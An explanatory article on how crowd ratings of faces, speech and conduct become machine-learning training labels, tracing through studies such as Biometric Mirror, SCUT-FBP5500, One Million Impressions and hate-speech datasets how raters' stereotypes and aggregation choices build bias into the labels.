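# Bias in aggregated human judgements used as training labels for machine learning

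## How an opinion becomes a training label

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the answer the program should give. Sometimes the answer is a matter of record, but often it is not, so developers ask people for their opinions, such as how attractive a face is, whether a comment is offensive, or which of two chatbot replies is better. They combine these opinions into a single answer and train the program on it. If the people share a prejudice, the combined answer can carry it, and the program can learn it.

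Two public demonstrations have let people look into a camera and receive a score of this kind for their faces.

### Biometric Mirror and How Normal Am I

In mid-2018 the University of Melbourne installed a large screen and a camera beside a library on its Parkville campus. The system, called Biometric Mirror, took one photograph of each passer-by who raised a hand to consent. It then displayed what it had inferred, adding a line every three seconds. It listed 14 traits: age, gender, race, emotion, kindness, happiness, commonness, responsibility, attractiveness, sociability, introversion, aggressiveness, weirdness and emotional stability. Finally, the visitor read a scenario based on one of the traits. For example, a person with a high weirdness score was asked to imagine health professionals receiving the result and urging counselling. The researchers logged 798 sessions over 50 days. They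 had designed the system as a provocation, to find out what people think of facial analysis, not as a psychological test.

Niels Wouters, who led the project, explained the number beside "weirdness" in the University of Melbourne's *Biometric Mirror highlights flaws in artificial intelligence*, saying that the system "only calculates the estimated public perception towards facial appearance". The "public" here is a crowd of people who had rated photographs of strangers some years before, and their perception is "estimated" because none of them ever saw the visitor.

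The crowd's ratings came with a collection of photographs that Bainbridge, Isola and Oliva offer to other researchers in *10k US Adult Faces Database*. It contains 10,168 photographs of faces, of which 2,222 have ratings. *Biometric Mirror* (2019), by Wouters, Kelly and colleagues, reports that 1,274 people supplied the ratings. Each person rated 26 photographs on average, which gives about 15 ratings per photograph, but some people rated far more than others. Wouters and colleagues report a standard deviation of 68, so at least one person must have rated more than 200 photographs.

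The database includes a rating for "normal". Song, Atalla and colleagues (2017) trained their own models on the same faces. *Learning to see people like people*, their paper, lists all 20 pairs of opposites that the raters worked through, from attractive/unattractive to trustworthy/untrustworthy. One pair is normal/weird, and others are close to it in meaning: typical/atypical, common/uncommon and familiar/unfamiliar. Biometric Mirror displayed weirdness and commonness but not "normal".

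The system predicted poorly. Some traits had few training photographs, so the researchers reduced the original scale, which ran from 1 to 9 (Wouters and colleagues give it as 1 to 10), to three levels (low, average and high). The level the system assigned matched the crowd's 58.7 percent of the time. Wouters and colleagues call most of its predictions close to random. That is a little harsh if the three levels were about equally common, since random guessing would then be right a third of the time.

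The Dutch artist Tijmen Schep made the second demonstration, a website called How Normal Am I?, in 2020. He was then artist in residence at SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of artificial intelligence. The site runs in the visitor's browser and uses the webcam to estimate beauty, age, gender, emotion, body mass index and life expectancy while Schep explains each step on video. SHERPA later counted more than 700,000 views. According to SHERPA's press release, *How Normal Am I*, the beauty model learned from photographs scored by Chinese students, which gave it "a Chinese sensibility" about what is attractive.

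Schep's site compares each visitor with earlier ones, so "normal" in its title means close to an average. No rater judged how normal anyone looked for the site, unlike in the other system, where "normal" is a crowd's opinion of a face. In the discussion under Boing Boing's *"How Normal Am I" uses your webcam and algorithms to tell you*, one visitor reported a result of 75 percent normal and attributed the missing quarter partly to being older than most other visitors and partly to having moved the mouse too little.

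### One face and five raters

Biometric Mirror's procedure, which developers call supervised learning, is closer to fitting a formula than to searching through a set of photographs. The university's announcement and a companion article in Pursuit (2018), its online magazine, both describe the system as comparing a visitor's photograph with the photographs that the crowd had rated. That description is fair for a general reader, though it suggests such a search. One invented face is enough to illustrate the procedure from start to finish.

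Five raters, whom many papers call "annotators" or "labelers", look at a photograph of a woman and score her attractiveness from 1 to 5. They answer 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The developer stores the average, 3.2, with the photograph. That number is the label, the answer attached to a training example.

Aggregation combines several raters' judgements of one item into a single label, and the label depends on the rule used. If five raters score a face 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, averaging, the usual choice for scores, gives 3.2. The median, or middle score, is 3, and a majority vote, which keeps the most common score, gives 2. Averaging also hides how far the raters disagreed. A second face with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 would get the same 3.2, although its raters were nearly unanimous.

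Real datasets do this on a larger scale. For *SCUT-FBP5500*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2018) had 60 volunteers score 5,500 faces from 1 to 5 for attractiveness. They stored the average for each face and called it "the ground-truth", the standard machine learning term for labels that developers treat as correct, whether those labels record measurements or opinions. When the labels record opinions, the term makes sincere disagreement with the average look like a small error in the data. Liang and colleagues classed any score more than two points from the average as an outlier, and they removed these scores, 1,177 out of 330,000, before charting the distribution. The invented rater's score of 5 was 1.8 points from the average, so it would have been kept.

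With the labels in place, training can begin. To a computer a photograph is a long list of numbers that record the colour of each dot. A model is a formula that takes in this list and puts out a score, and it contains adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that determine which patterns in the picture raise the score and which lower it. Suppose that at first the formula gives the invented face a 2.6. The label is 3.2, so it has missed by 0.6. The training program makes small changes to the adjustable numbers so that misses like this shrink across thousands of photographs at once. A common measure of the total miss is the mean squared error:

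(1/N) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of photographs, xᵢ is the i-th photograph, f(xᵢ) is the score the formula gives it, and yᵢ is its label. The five raters appear in this expression only through yᵢ, which doesn't record who they were, what they had in mind or how much they differed.

Song and colleagues took a common shortcut. They used networks that other researchers had already trained for other jobs to turn each face into a set of measurements, and fitted only a simple last step, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. For most traits, measurements from a network trained to recognise everyday objects worked slightly better than those from networks trained only on faces. The method needs pictures, numbers to go with them, and some regular connection between the two, but no theory of beauty or character.

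Developers fit a model to one set of examples, the training set, and check it on another, the test set, because a model could do well on the photographs it was fitted to by memorising them. Liang and colleagues trained on 3,300 of their photographs of faces and tested on the other 2,200. Song and colleagues used 64 percent of theirs for training, 16 percent for choosing the model's settings (the validation set) and 20 percent for testing, and they repeated the process on 50 random divisions of the data.

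The best model that Liang and colleagues tested reached a correlation of 0.88 with the held-back labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and its typical error was about a third of a point. That is a good result, but the test labels are averages of the same 60 volunteers' scores. The test therefore shows that the model can predict the average score those volunteers would give a new face, but not whether their scores are correct or whether a score of this kind can be correct at all.

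Finally, a new person whom no one has rated sits down at the webcam, and the model returns 3.6. This is an estimate of the average rating the original raters would have given that person. *Predicting First Impressions with Deep Learning* (2016), which presents a similar system, describes such an output as "what the crowd might say about a face image".

### Labels that a fact can correct

A developer who knows a person's date of birth and the date of a photograph can calculate the age label from the two. If a model predicts 34 for a woman of 41, it is wrong by seven years, even if every human rater would also have said 34. Attractiveness, by contrast, has no independent record to check against. If a model predicts 3.6 for a face labelled 3.2, its prediction differs from some people's opinions, and the only way to check the label is to ask more people.

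Song and colleagues separate objective properties of a face, including age, gender, expression and identity, from subjective impressions such as attractiveness and trustworthiness. They add that the social impressions rarely correspond to reality, "except, perhaps, attractiveness". The exception makes sense because being attractive may largely consist in other people finding you attractive. Trustworthiness depends on how a person behaves, and fifteen strangers looking at a photograph have no evidence about that.

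Whether a label records a fact or an opinion depends on where it came from, not on the name of the trait. *Predicting First Impressions with Deep Learning* covers dominance, trustworthiness and IQ. Tests exist for IQ, but the model learned from the impressions of volunteers on a website, so it predicts people's guesses rather than test scores. According to Wouters and colleagues, the database behind Biometric Mirror records even race as raters perceived it. A column headed "race" or "IQ" looks factual, and a developer who downloads the file has to read the documentation to learn that it contains opinions. Bainbridge and colleagues report on their own page that their database has been downloaded over 2,500 times, from 105 countries.

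Liang and colleagues took some of its photographs for the Caucasian part of their dataset and had their own volunteers score them again. The same face may therefore have one ground truth for attractiveness in Melbourne and a different one in Guangzhou without anyone having made an error, because attractiveness, unlike date of birth, is a matter of opinion.

### Where bias can enter

Label bias occurs when labels systematically depend on group membership but are not supposed to. For example, faces of one ethnic group or age might get lower trustworthiness scores because of their ethnicity or age. The question, the raters or the aggregation rule can introduce this bias, and the model can add its own.

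Asking raters how weird a stranger looks on a scale from 1 to 9 assumes that faces can be more or less weird and that a number can express the difference. The developer's choice of word can also affect the labels. Song and colleagues analysed 40 ratings made up of 20 pairs of opposites, such as "weird" and "normal", and found that it took 24 independent dimensions to explain 95 percent of the variation. If the two ratings in every pair had been exact opposites, 20 dimensions would have explained all of it. "Weird" is therefore probably not just the reverse of "normal".

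The volunteers who scored faces for Liang and colleagues were Asian and aged 18 to 27, with an average age of 21.6. The faces ranged in age from 15 to 60. The ground truth therefore reflects how people of about 21 tend to judge the looks of 60-year-olds, without any ratings from people that age.

The aggregation rule determines which raters' answers affect the label. An average lets a minority of raters shift the label slightly towards their answers, while a majority vote discards those answers. Biometric Mirror's reduction to three levels also discarded information, since it removed any differences between faces within the same level.

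A model can make errors even when its labels are sound, because it may respond to things the raters did not consider. In The Next Web's *This EU-funded AI rates how hideous your face is* (2020), a reporter describes raising his beauty score considerably by moving closer to the camera. Such errors become bias when they affect some groups more than others. The article also quotes a comment by Schep on the technology forum Hacker News, which says that in his experience the results vary less for white men and can be less predictable for other ethnicities, especially Asian people. Biometric Mirror's database was 82.67 percent Caucasian, so its model had few examples of other people to learn from.

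A test set can reveal only some of these biases. By comparing a model's predictions with the test labels for each group, a developer can find out whether it does worse on one group's faces than on another's. But a bias that came from the question, the raters or the aggregation rule is already in the test labels, so a model that reproduces it exactly gets a perfect score.

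## What ratings of attractiveness and normality measure

Psychologists distinguish reliability from validity, which helps in judging what agreement in ratings shows. Reliability is how closely raters, or two halves of a pool of raters, agree with each other. Validity is whether a number measures the quality it is named after.

### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose ten people rate four faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 5. A researcher divides the raters at random into two groups of five and averages each group's scores for each face. The four faces get 2.0, 3.0, 3.4 and 4.4 from one group and 2.2, 2.6, 3.8 and 4.2 from the other. The correlation between these two lists, 0.93, is the split-half reliability. Because the result of a single split depends partly on chance, researchers usually average the results of many random splits. The correlation also understates the reliability of the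 whole pool, since each half has only five raters. The usual correction is 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves, which gives 0.96 for all ten raters.

If the researcher lent each of the four people 20 euros and only the one with the highest score never paid it back, the reliability would still be 0.96, because the calculation uses only the ratings. High reliability therefore doesn't show that the ratings track honesty. But if the two halves had disagreed about which faces looked trustworthy, their average could hardly have tracked honesty.

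People agree surprisingly well about how trustworthy a face looks. *Face evaluation*, a 2025 review by Todorov, Oh and colleagues, compares average ratings of the same faces from two groups of people, collected more than ten years apart, and finds a correlation of 0.88. Across 11 world regions, the correlations between regional averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. But according to *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* (Keles, Lin and Adolphs, 2021), most social judgements from faces are invalid or of unknown validity, because a face generally does not reveal a person's character.

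People can agree about a trait they cannot see if they all respond to the same irrelevant cue. Todorov's group built a model from ratings of faces with neutral expressions, then exaggerated the features that made a face look more or less trustworthy. Faces at the trustworthy extreme looked happy, and those at the untrustworthy extreme looked angry. Almost everyone will therefore tend to give a higher trustworthiness rating to someone whose mouth turns up slightly at rest, whether or not that person is trustworthy.

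A trait's name may also be more specific than what its ratings measure. Todorov and colleagues report that trustworthiness ratings correlate at about 0.92, in the median region, with a general good-or-bad impression calculated from 12 other judgements. Ratings labelled "trustworthy" may therefore measure little more than how pleasant each face looked. Keles and colleagues likewise warn that a model that predicts who looks like a criminal may have learned a different trait that people associate with criminals, such as masculinity.

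### One Million Impressions

Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, set out to model such impressions on a large scale. They used StyleGAN2, a program that generates photorealistic faces of people who do not exist, to make about 10,000 images. They discarded images with obvious faults, such as distorted features or stray hands, and kept 1,004.

They then recruited 4,157 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each session, a participant rated 100 faces on a single attribute, and rated 20 of them again as a check on consistency. Participants used a slider between two poles, such as "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy", and received $1.50 per session. The researchers did not define the attributes. At least 30 people rated each face on each of the 34 attributes, for a little over a million judgements.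 Peterson and colleagues' download page, *One Million Impressions*, lists a raw total of about 1.3 million, roughly what 10,974 sessions of 120 judgements would produce.

StyleGAN2 represents every face it makes as a list of 512 numbers. For each attribute the researchers fitted a simple formula to these numbers:

y = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

Here y is the predicted average rating, the z's are the numbers that describe the face, and the w's are fitted weights. The researchers tested the formula on faces they had left out of the fitting and measured R², the share of the variation in average ratings between faces that the formula accounts for. R² was between just above 0.5 and almost 0.8 for all attributes except "typical", "familiar" and "gay".

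No model could have reached 1, because the average of 30 ratings is not perfectly stable. Peterson and colleagues estimated the ceiling for each attribute by squaring the split-half correlation and averaging over 100 random splits. A pool like the ten invented raters would have a ceiling of just under 0.87. The model came close to the ceiling for "familiar", so its low score there reflects disagreement among the raters more than a weak model. This makes sense, since each rater knows different people. "Typical" is the nearest of the 34 attributes to "normal", and ratings of it may similarly depend on whom each rater is used to seeing.

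The researchers also tested the formulas in 20 experiments with about 1,000 new participants, shifting faces up or down on one of ten attributes. The ratings moved in the intended direction every time, except when the researchers tried to make photographs of real people look more familiar. This is good evidence that the formulas capture what drives people's impressions. But when the researchers made a face look smarter, the program sometimes added glasses. Glasses don't make anyone smarter, so the formula for "smart" is a valid measure of how smart a face looks to these raters, but not of intelligence.

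Peterson and colleagues distinguish attributes that people read off a face, such as age and body fat, from those they read into it, such as trustworthiness. Raters can misjudge someone's age, but the face does contain evidence of it. For attributes like trustworthiness, the researchers warn that their data reflect "systematic biases and stereotypes about attributes shared by the population of raters". They describe the raters as mostly White and North American. About 71 percent identified as White only, and their average age was about 39. The face images, which StyleGAN2 generated, also included too few Black faces. On the download page, the researchers repeat the warning and ask anyone who reuses the data to distinguish impressions from real traits.

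The meaning of "attractive" can depend on which faces are being rated. In earlier studies, faces rated as attractive also tended to be rated as competent (an example of the halo effect), with correlations as high as 0.8. In Peterson and colleagues' dataset, the correlation between "smart" and "attractive" was 0.01, a difference they attribute partly to the children's faces in the set. Raters probably interpret "attractive" differently when judging a toddler than when judging an adult.

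### Shared and private taste

Ratings of attractiveness have a stronger claim to being valid than ratings of trustworthiness, because attractiveness is largely a matter of what other people think. The average of many people's ratings can measure it if their tastes overlap enough for the average to be meaningful.

There is good evidence that standards of attractiveness overlap across cultures. *A data-driven test for cross-cultural differences in face preferences* (Zhang, Holzleitner and colleagues) reviews studies in which Japanese people and the Hadza of Tanzania preferred symmetrical and average faces, much as Westerners do. Both Japanese and Western participants also preferred faces that researchers had made more feminine. Babies, who have had little time to absorb a culture, look longer at faces that adults find attractive. The 2026 study *Do infants have a sense of beauty?* extends this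 finding to moving dot patterns, linking adults' beauty ratings of the patterns to how long infants attended to them. It suggests that a sense of beauty may influence behaviour by four months of age.

In *Researchers find AI spontaneously develops a sense of facial beauty without training*, Petrova (2026) reported on PsyPost that neural networks can recognise beauty with no "exposure to human preferences". If that were so, beauty ratings might track something independent of the raters. In the study behind the story, *The Spontaneous Emergence of “A Sense of Beauty”*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave AlexNet, a well-known image network, random weights instead of trained ones. They then showed it 10,350 generated pictures of Asian women's faces at graded levels of beauty. About 2.4 percent of the units in its last filtering layer responded differently to different levels.

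The network had no exposure to human preferences, but Shu and colleagues used them to make the pictures. They made a face more or less beautiful by moving it along a direction derived from existing aesthetic labels. They also trained a separate classifier to identify the more beautiful of two faces from the units' responses, using the levels as the correct answers. The classifier did better than chance on photographs of 200 real women whom 100 people had rated, but could not reliably tell apart faces of the same level. The experiment therefore shows that random filters preserve enough of a picture for a trained classifier to detect a difference that people had already labelled, but not that a network can find beauty by itself. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one standard of beauty, and Petrova repeats this, but her article does not mention where the levels came from.

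Studies that separate shared from individual taste find a lot of both. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived*, asked 40 Western European and 40 Chinese men to each rate 1,950 randomly generated women's faces, then fitted a separate model to each man's ratings. Both groups tended to prefer smaller faces with prominent foreheads and dark eyelids. The Europeans also liked pouting mouths and darker, redder skin, while the Chinese men liked higher nose bridges, pointed chins and lighter skin. Cultural group and individual taste explained similar amounts of the variation in the men's preferences. The raters were all young men and the faces all represented women of 25, so the proportions could well differ for other people.

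High reliability can hide how much individuals disagree. Zhang and colleagues used groups of only 15 raters and got values of Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, between 0.80 and 0.88. Alpha is roughly the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of the same size. It depends on the number of raters, k, and on the average correlation between two individual raters, r:

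α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 15 raters, an alpha of 0.80 corresponds to an average correlation between pairs of raters of about 0.21, and an alpha of 0.88 to about 0.33. Two people picked from these groups would agree only loosely about who is attractive, although the group averages are stable.

The imbalance is greater still for trustworthiness. Todorov and colleagues report that differences between faces on which raters agree explain less than 10 percent of the variation in ratings that isn't noise. The rest comes from differences between raters, including which particular faces each of them trusts. They report that private judgement also outweighs shared judgement for other complex traits, and that the reverse holds only for simple ones such as age and masculinity. A model trained on averages can therefore predict a crowd's average opinion of a face well but any one person's opinion poorly.

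### Three meanings of "normal"

"Normal" can mean average, unimpaired or approved. Red hair is unusual but healthy, tooth decay is common but unhealthy, and facial tattoos are not an illness, but some employers disapprove of them. Someone rating a face for normality may have any of these meanings in mind. Goethe-Institut's *What Do Normal People Look Like?* describes an online project, Normalizi.ng, in which visitors see pairs of noses, mouths, eyes and faces and swipe towards the one that looks more "normal". The software turns the swipes into scores, but a swipe doesn't record which meaning the visitor had in mind.

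The English scientist Francis Galton, who later founded the eugenics movement, tried to photograph the average face. In *Composite Portraits* (1879), he explained that if a portrait needed an 80-second exposure, he could expose one plate to eight different portraits for ten seconds each. Features that most of the faces shared came out dark and sharp, and individual peculiarities almost vanished.

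Galton first blended photographs of men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery, hoping to find what criminals look like. The blended faces were "much better looking" than the originals. He concluded that he had portrayed the man who is liable to fall into crime, not the criminal. A simpler explanation is that the men had no criminal features in common, so the blending did not preserve any. Either way, he found the average face agreeable even though society strongly disapproved of the group, because an average shows what the faces in it look like and does not measure approval of the people.

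Galton's composites kept some information that an average score loses. The width of a blurred outline showed how much the faces differed. In a later letter, reprinted in *Composite portraiture*, he insisted that a composite is an aggregate and not a mean, because it still contains faint traces of the less common lines. The stored label of 3.2 for the invented face in the previous section doesn't show how much the ratings varied.

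Zhan and colleagues found that the features their participants preferred lay more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average, towards the edge of the natural range, so the average face is not the most beautiful one. Galton thought that every composite was better looking than its components. Blending faces removes blemishes, which differ from person to person, so a composite can look better than its components even though the face people like best may be an unusual one.

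Surgeons who repair cleft lips and other facial differences mainly need "normal" to mean "unimpaired". *Personalized quantification of facial normality* (Boyaci, Serpedin and Stotland, 2020) first measured how far a patient's photograph was from an average male or female face. For 25 patients photographed before and after surgery, this distance changed by only 2.69 percent on average, and 76 percent of the faces improved by this measure. An eight-year-old differs from an average adult in so many ways that repairing the lip hardly changes the distance.

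Their second method compares each face with an edited version of itself. The software searches for the generated face that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ × (difference from the patient's photograph) + λ₂ × (distance from the average face)

The two λ weights set the balance between keeping the edited face close to the patient's and moving it towards the average. A small neural network converts the differences between the original and edited faces into a normality score. With this method, the measured change for the same 25 patients was 48.87 percent, and 96 percent of the faces counted as improved. This contrast on the same pictures is fairly direct evidence that "average" and "unimpaired" are different things.

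The score itself depends on opinion, because Boyaci and colleagues trained the network on 80 volunteers' ratings of 150 images, from 1 ("most deformed") to 7 ("most normal"). Its predictions for 60 new images correlated at 0.90 with the average ratings from 50 other people. A high correlation was easier to achieve because half of the new images were generated faces, nearly all of which scored close to 7, while the median for the photographs of real people was 3.3.

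Boyaci and colleagues call their measure objective, but they admit that training it on human ratings "built" human bias into it, which they say could be seen as a limitation or a strength. It is a strength if a surgeon wants to know how strangers will react to a face, which is close to approval, but a limitation if the surgeon wants to know how impaired the patient is, since a photograph doesn't show whether a child can eat and speak comfortably. The average face was also biased. It looked female, and they suggest this was probably because the generator had learned from more pictures of women.

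People judge conduct as normal or abnormal too, and developers have trained models on those judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), by Jiang and colleagues, introduced Delphi, a model that answers questions about whether an action is acceptable. They trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, taken unchanged from datasets that crowdworkers had labelled. They call these judgements descriptive, meaning they record what people think, not necessarily what is right.

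Delphi's norms are mostly about what people approve of, which differs from how often they do it. Many drivers who speed would say that one shouldn't. But other kinds of norm are mixed in. A critical reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), cites Delphi's answer that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", which is medical advice, and its answer that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), crowdworkers for one of the source datasets made separate entries for good and bad, cultural pressure, and legality. Delphi's answer "It's bad" does not distinguish between them.

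### What "bias" means without a true value

In statistics, bias usually means a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value, as when raters guess most people's ages too low. Ratings can be biased in this sense only if there is a true value to compare them with.

A score can also differ from the views of the population it is meant to represent. If a developer advertises a score as "what people find attractive" but all the raters were students, the score may be a biased estimate of public opinion, even though there is no fact about beauty for it to measure. The selection of items can cause the same problem. *A Word on Machine Ethics* objects that Delphi's training situations would have to represent all situations that call for moral judgement, and that it is unclear how anyone could establish that they do.

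Even a perfectly accurate summary of public opinion can contain label bias, the unwanted dependence of labels on group membership, because the public can be prejudiced.

All three can be tried on Zhang and colleagues' data. Their raters scored photographs of 50 Chinese men, 50 Chinese women, 50 White British men and 50 White British women for attractiveness, from 1 to 7. Each rater scored only faces of the opposite sex. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' average scores. Each gap is the Chinese average minus the White British average.

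| Raters | Chinese men | White British men | Gap | Chinese women | White British women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White British | 2.82 | 3.12 | −0.30 | 2.85 | 2.80 | +0.05 |
| Chinese, living in the UK | 2.32 | 2.81 | −0.49 | 2.95 | 3.05 | −0.10 |
| Chinese, living in China | 2.54 | 3.24 | −0.70 | 2.80 | 2.83 | −0.03 |

All three groups of women gave the Chinese men lower scores on average, and the gap was largest among the women living in China. The men rated Chinese and White British women almost equally.

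No record exists of how attractive the 50 Chinese men really were, so nobody can call the gap of 0.70 a factual error or defend it as an accurate measurement.

Whether the gap misrepresents a population depends on which population the score is meant to describe. The 15 women in China were about 22 years old on average, and their ratings may be a fair estimate of what similar young women think of these photographs. The same ratings would overstate the gap by 0.40 if they were used to estimate what the White British women thought. The choice of photographs also matters, since 50 other Chinese men might have scored higher.

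Whether the gap in average ratings counts as bias depends on what the label is used for. A psychologist who studies preferences would want to keep the gap, because it is part of what they study. If a company used a model trained on these averages to screen job applicants' photographs, the gap would count against Chinese men for a reason unrelated to the work, and most people would object to that. A dating app that ranked profiles by predicted score is a harder case, because users choose partners partly by looks, but the ranking would make Chinese men less visible even to women who prefer them.

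The agreement between Chinese and British raters shows that the difference in scores reflects these raters' average preferences. It is evidence that the ratings are reliable, but it cannot settle whether ethnicity ought to affect the score. The ratings also do not show why the women preferred the faces they did, because a prejudice shared by all three groups would produce the same kind of agreement as a shared taste.

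## How raters' prejudices enter the labels

Researchers have found several ways for prejudice to enter a label, some of which have little to do with the rater's own opinions. To find out why raters score one group lower than another, researchers can vary one thing at a time, such as the face, the question or what the raters know, or ask professional data labelers how they decide.

### Stereotypes about the person in the picture

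For *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues asked 98 people to guess strangers' incomes from photographs. The photographs came from FairFace, a collection designed to be balanced by ethnicity, sex and age. The researchers picked four men and four women from each of seven ethnic groups, all roughly 27 to 40 years old, facing the camera with a neutral expression and no glasses or hat. They also recruited 14 raters from each group, half of them women, in 21 countries.

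Each rater saw 14 portraits, one man and one woman from each group, and moved a slider between "low" and "high" income. The raters also scored each person's warmth, competence, status and competition, which psychologists use to describe stereotypes. To measure how strongly ethnicity affected the guesses, the researchers used partial eta squared:

η²ₚ = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error))

SS(effect) is the variation in scores that goes with the factor being tested, and SS(error) is the unexplained variation. The value was 0.35 for the ethnicity of the person in the portrait, which is large, and 0.06 for the ethnicity of the rater, which could easily be chance. The two values are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from comparing scores given by the same rater and the second from comparing different raters, who may use a slider differently. But they suggest that raters from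 all seven groups shared much of the same pattern.

Raters from different ethnic groups differed somewhat in which portraits they thought belonged to high earners (the interaction between the rater's and the stranger's ethnicity was 0.14). Neither the rater's sex nor the stranger's had a significant effect on the guesses.

The income guesses rose with the ratings of status (a correlation of 0.77), competence (0.54) and competition (0.43), but not with warmth (0.05). Haliburton and colleagues conclude that stereotypes affect the labels. The correlation with status is weak evidence for this, because asking about a stranger's status is almost the same as asking about their income. The effect of the portrait's ethnicity is better evidence, because the raters had only a face to judge from.

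The study used only eight photographs for each ethnic group, so some of the difference may come from those particular pictures. The researchers charted the guesses for each group but deliberately did not analyse which groups the raters favoured. The real incomes of the 56 people are unknown, so some of the guesses may have matched real differences between the groups' average incomes. Even then, a label that gives a well-paid person a low income because of their ethnicity is wrong about that person, and a model trained on such labels would learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of income.

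### The halo effect

Raters also tend to credit attractive people with unrelated good qualities, such as intelligence. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It is hard to study by comparing different people, because an attractive person might really be happier or more sociable than a less attractive one. Gulati, Martinez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is Beautiful is Still Good*, avoided this problem by comparing each person's picture with an edited version of it.

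The researchers ran photographs of 462 people through a popular beauty filter, software that alters features such as the skin, eyes, nose and lips. Then 2,748 people each rated ten of the 924 original and filtered images on seven-point scales. At least 25 people rated each image, and no one rated the same person both with and without the filter. The researchers used the median rating of each image.

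The filter raised the attractiveness rating of 96.1 percent of the people, typically by one point, and lowered nobody's. Raters also judged the same people to be more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy, although only the picture had changed.

The researchers then fitted a straight line for each trait, separately for the original and the filtered pictures:

trait rating = β₀ + β₁ × attractiveness rating

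The slope, β₁, is how many points the trait rating rises for each extra point of attractiveness. R² is again the share of variation explained.

| Trait | Slope, original | Slope, filtered | R², original | R², filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.327 | 0.036 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.181 | 0.069 |
| Sociability | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.363 | 0.321 |
| Happiness | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.261 | 0.186 |

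In the original pictures, the line predicts an intelligence rating of 4.08 for someone with an attractiveness of 3 and 4.98 for someone with a 6. In the filtered pictures, it predicts 4.47 and 4.83, so the advantage of the better-looking person shrinks from 0.90 to 0.36. The advantage in sociability hardly changes.

Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters could reduce the halo effect for intelligence and trustworthiness. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that above a certain level of attractiveness, better looks raise a person's ratings only slightly, and the filter lifts most people towards that level. This does not mean that the raters had become less prejudiced. They still judged people to be more intelligent because software had made them more attractive, but the differences between people shrank because nearly everyone benefited. In a collection of mostly filtered photographs,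 someone whose photograph had no filter would be at a disadvantage.

A halo effect can also carry a group difference from one label to another. In the ratings by women in China described in the previous section, Chinese men scored 0.70 points lower for attractiveness than White British men. If the slopes for the original pictures applied to those women, the halo effect alone would lower the Chinese men's ratings by 0.14 points for trustworthiness and 0.21 for intelligence, even if the women had no separate prejudice about either trait. The slopes may well differ for these women, since 83 percent of the raters in the filter study were white and 94 percent lived in the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada.

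Other stereotypes can counteract the halo effect. Both men and women rated women as more attractive than men but less intelligent, and the filter widened both gaps. A developer therefore cannot infer the bias in an "intelligence" label from attractiveness alone.

### Unfamiliar speech

Raters cannot see who wrote a comment, but its language may give them some idea. African American English is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammar and vocabulary. Some words that would be insults from an outsider are friendly between its speakers, and a rater who doesn't know this may label a greeting offensive.

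Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for this problem in collections of tweets that other researchers had labelled for abusive language. They used a program that estimates from a tweet's wording how likely it is to be in African American English. The higher the estimate, the more often raters had called the tweet offensive or abusive.

The team then trained classifiers, models that sort items into categories, on the labels. One of them flagged as offensive 46 percent of the African American English tweets that the raters had considered harmless, compared with 9 percent of the harmless tweets in English more typical of white Americans. The raters had already called more of the African American English tweets offensive, and the classifier added more errors of the same kind.

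The two sets of tweets could have differed in subject or in the amount of swearing, so these results alone do not show that the raters misjudged anything. In an experiment that helped to settle this, the researchers showed new raters tweets in African American English and told some of the raters the likely dialect or the author's likely race. Those raters were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive than raters who saw only the text. Because the tweets were the same, the difference came from what the raters knew.

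The labels may have changed because the information helped raters understand the tweets, in which case the new labels are more accurate. Or the information may have made raters reluctant to criticise a Black author, in which case they may have left some abusive tweets unflagged. Either way, a label made without this information depends partly on whether the rater happens to know the dialect.

Raters' attitudes affect their labels, as does their knowledge. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked people about their politics and their views on race and free speech, then had them rate the toxicity of posts that included anti-Black language, African American English and ordinary vulgarity. In one study 641 people rated the same 15 posts, and in another 173 people rated about 600. Conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs,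 tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic, and African American English as more toxic, than other raters did.

The researchers could not assign people their beliefs at random, so something else that goes with those beliefs might explain part of the difference. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the beliefs affected the ratings. A developer who checks only how many posts each rater flags could miss it, because a rater who overlooks some racist posts and flags some harmless ones may flag about as many overall as everyone else.

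### The question and the answers on offer

The questions put to raters can themselves be prejudiced. ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images first released in 2009, became a standard training set for image recognition. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, searched the web for pictures of each noun and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm which pictures fitted. This method works well for nouns like "strawberry", but ImageNet also had more than 2,800 categories of people, including "bad person", for which workers had to judge someone's character from a picture.

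In *Excavating AI* (2019), Crawford and Paglen report finding a child in sunglasses under the category "failure, loser" and a young man drinking beer under "alcoholic". A worker checking candidate pictures for "loser" could reject any of them, but could not object to the idea that a photograph can show a loser. The form recorded only which pictures fitted best, so a worker who tried to be helpful had to fall back on a stereotype.

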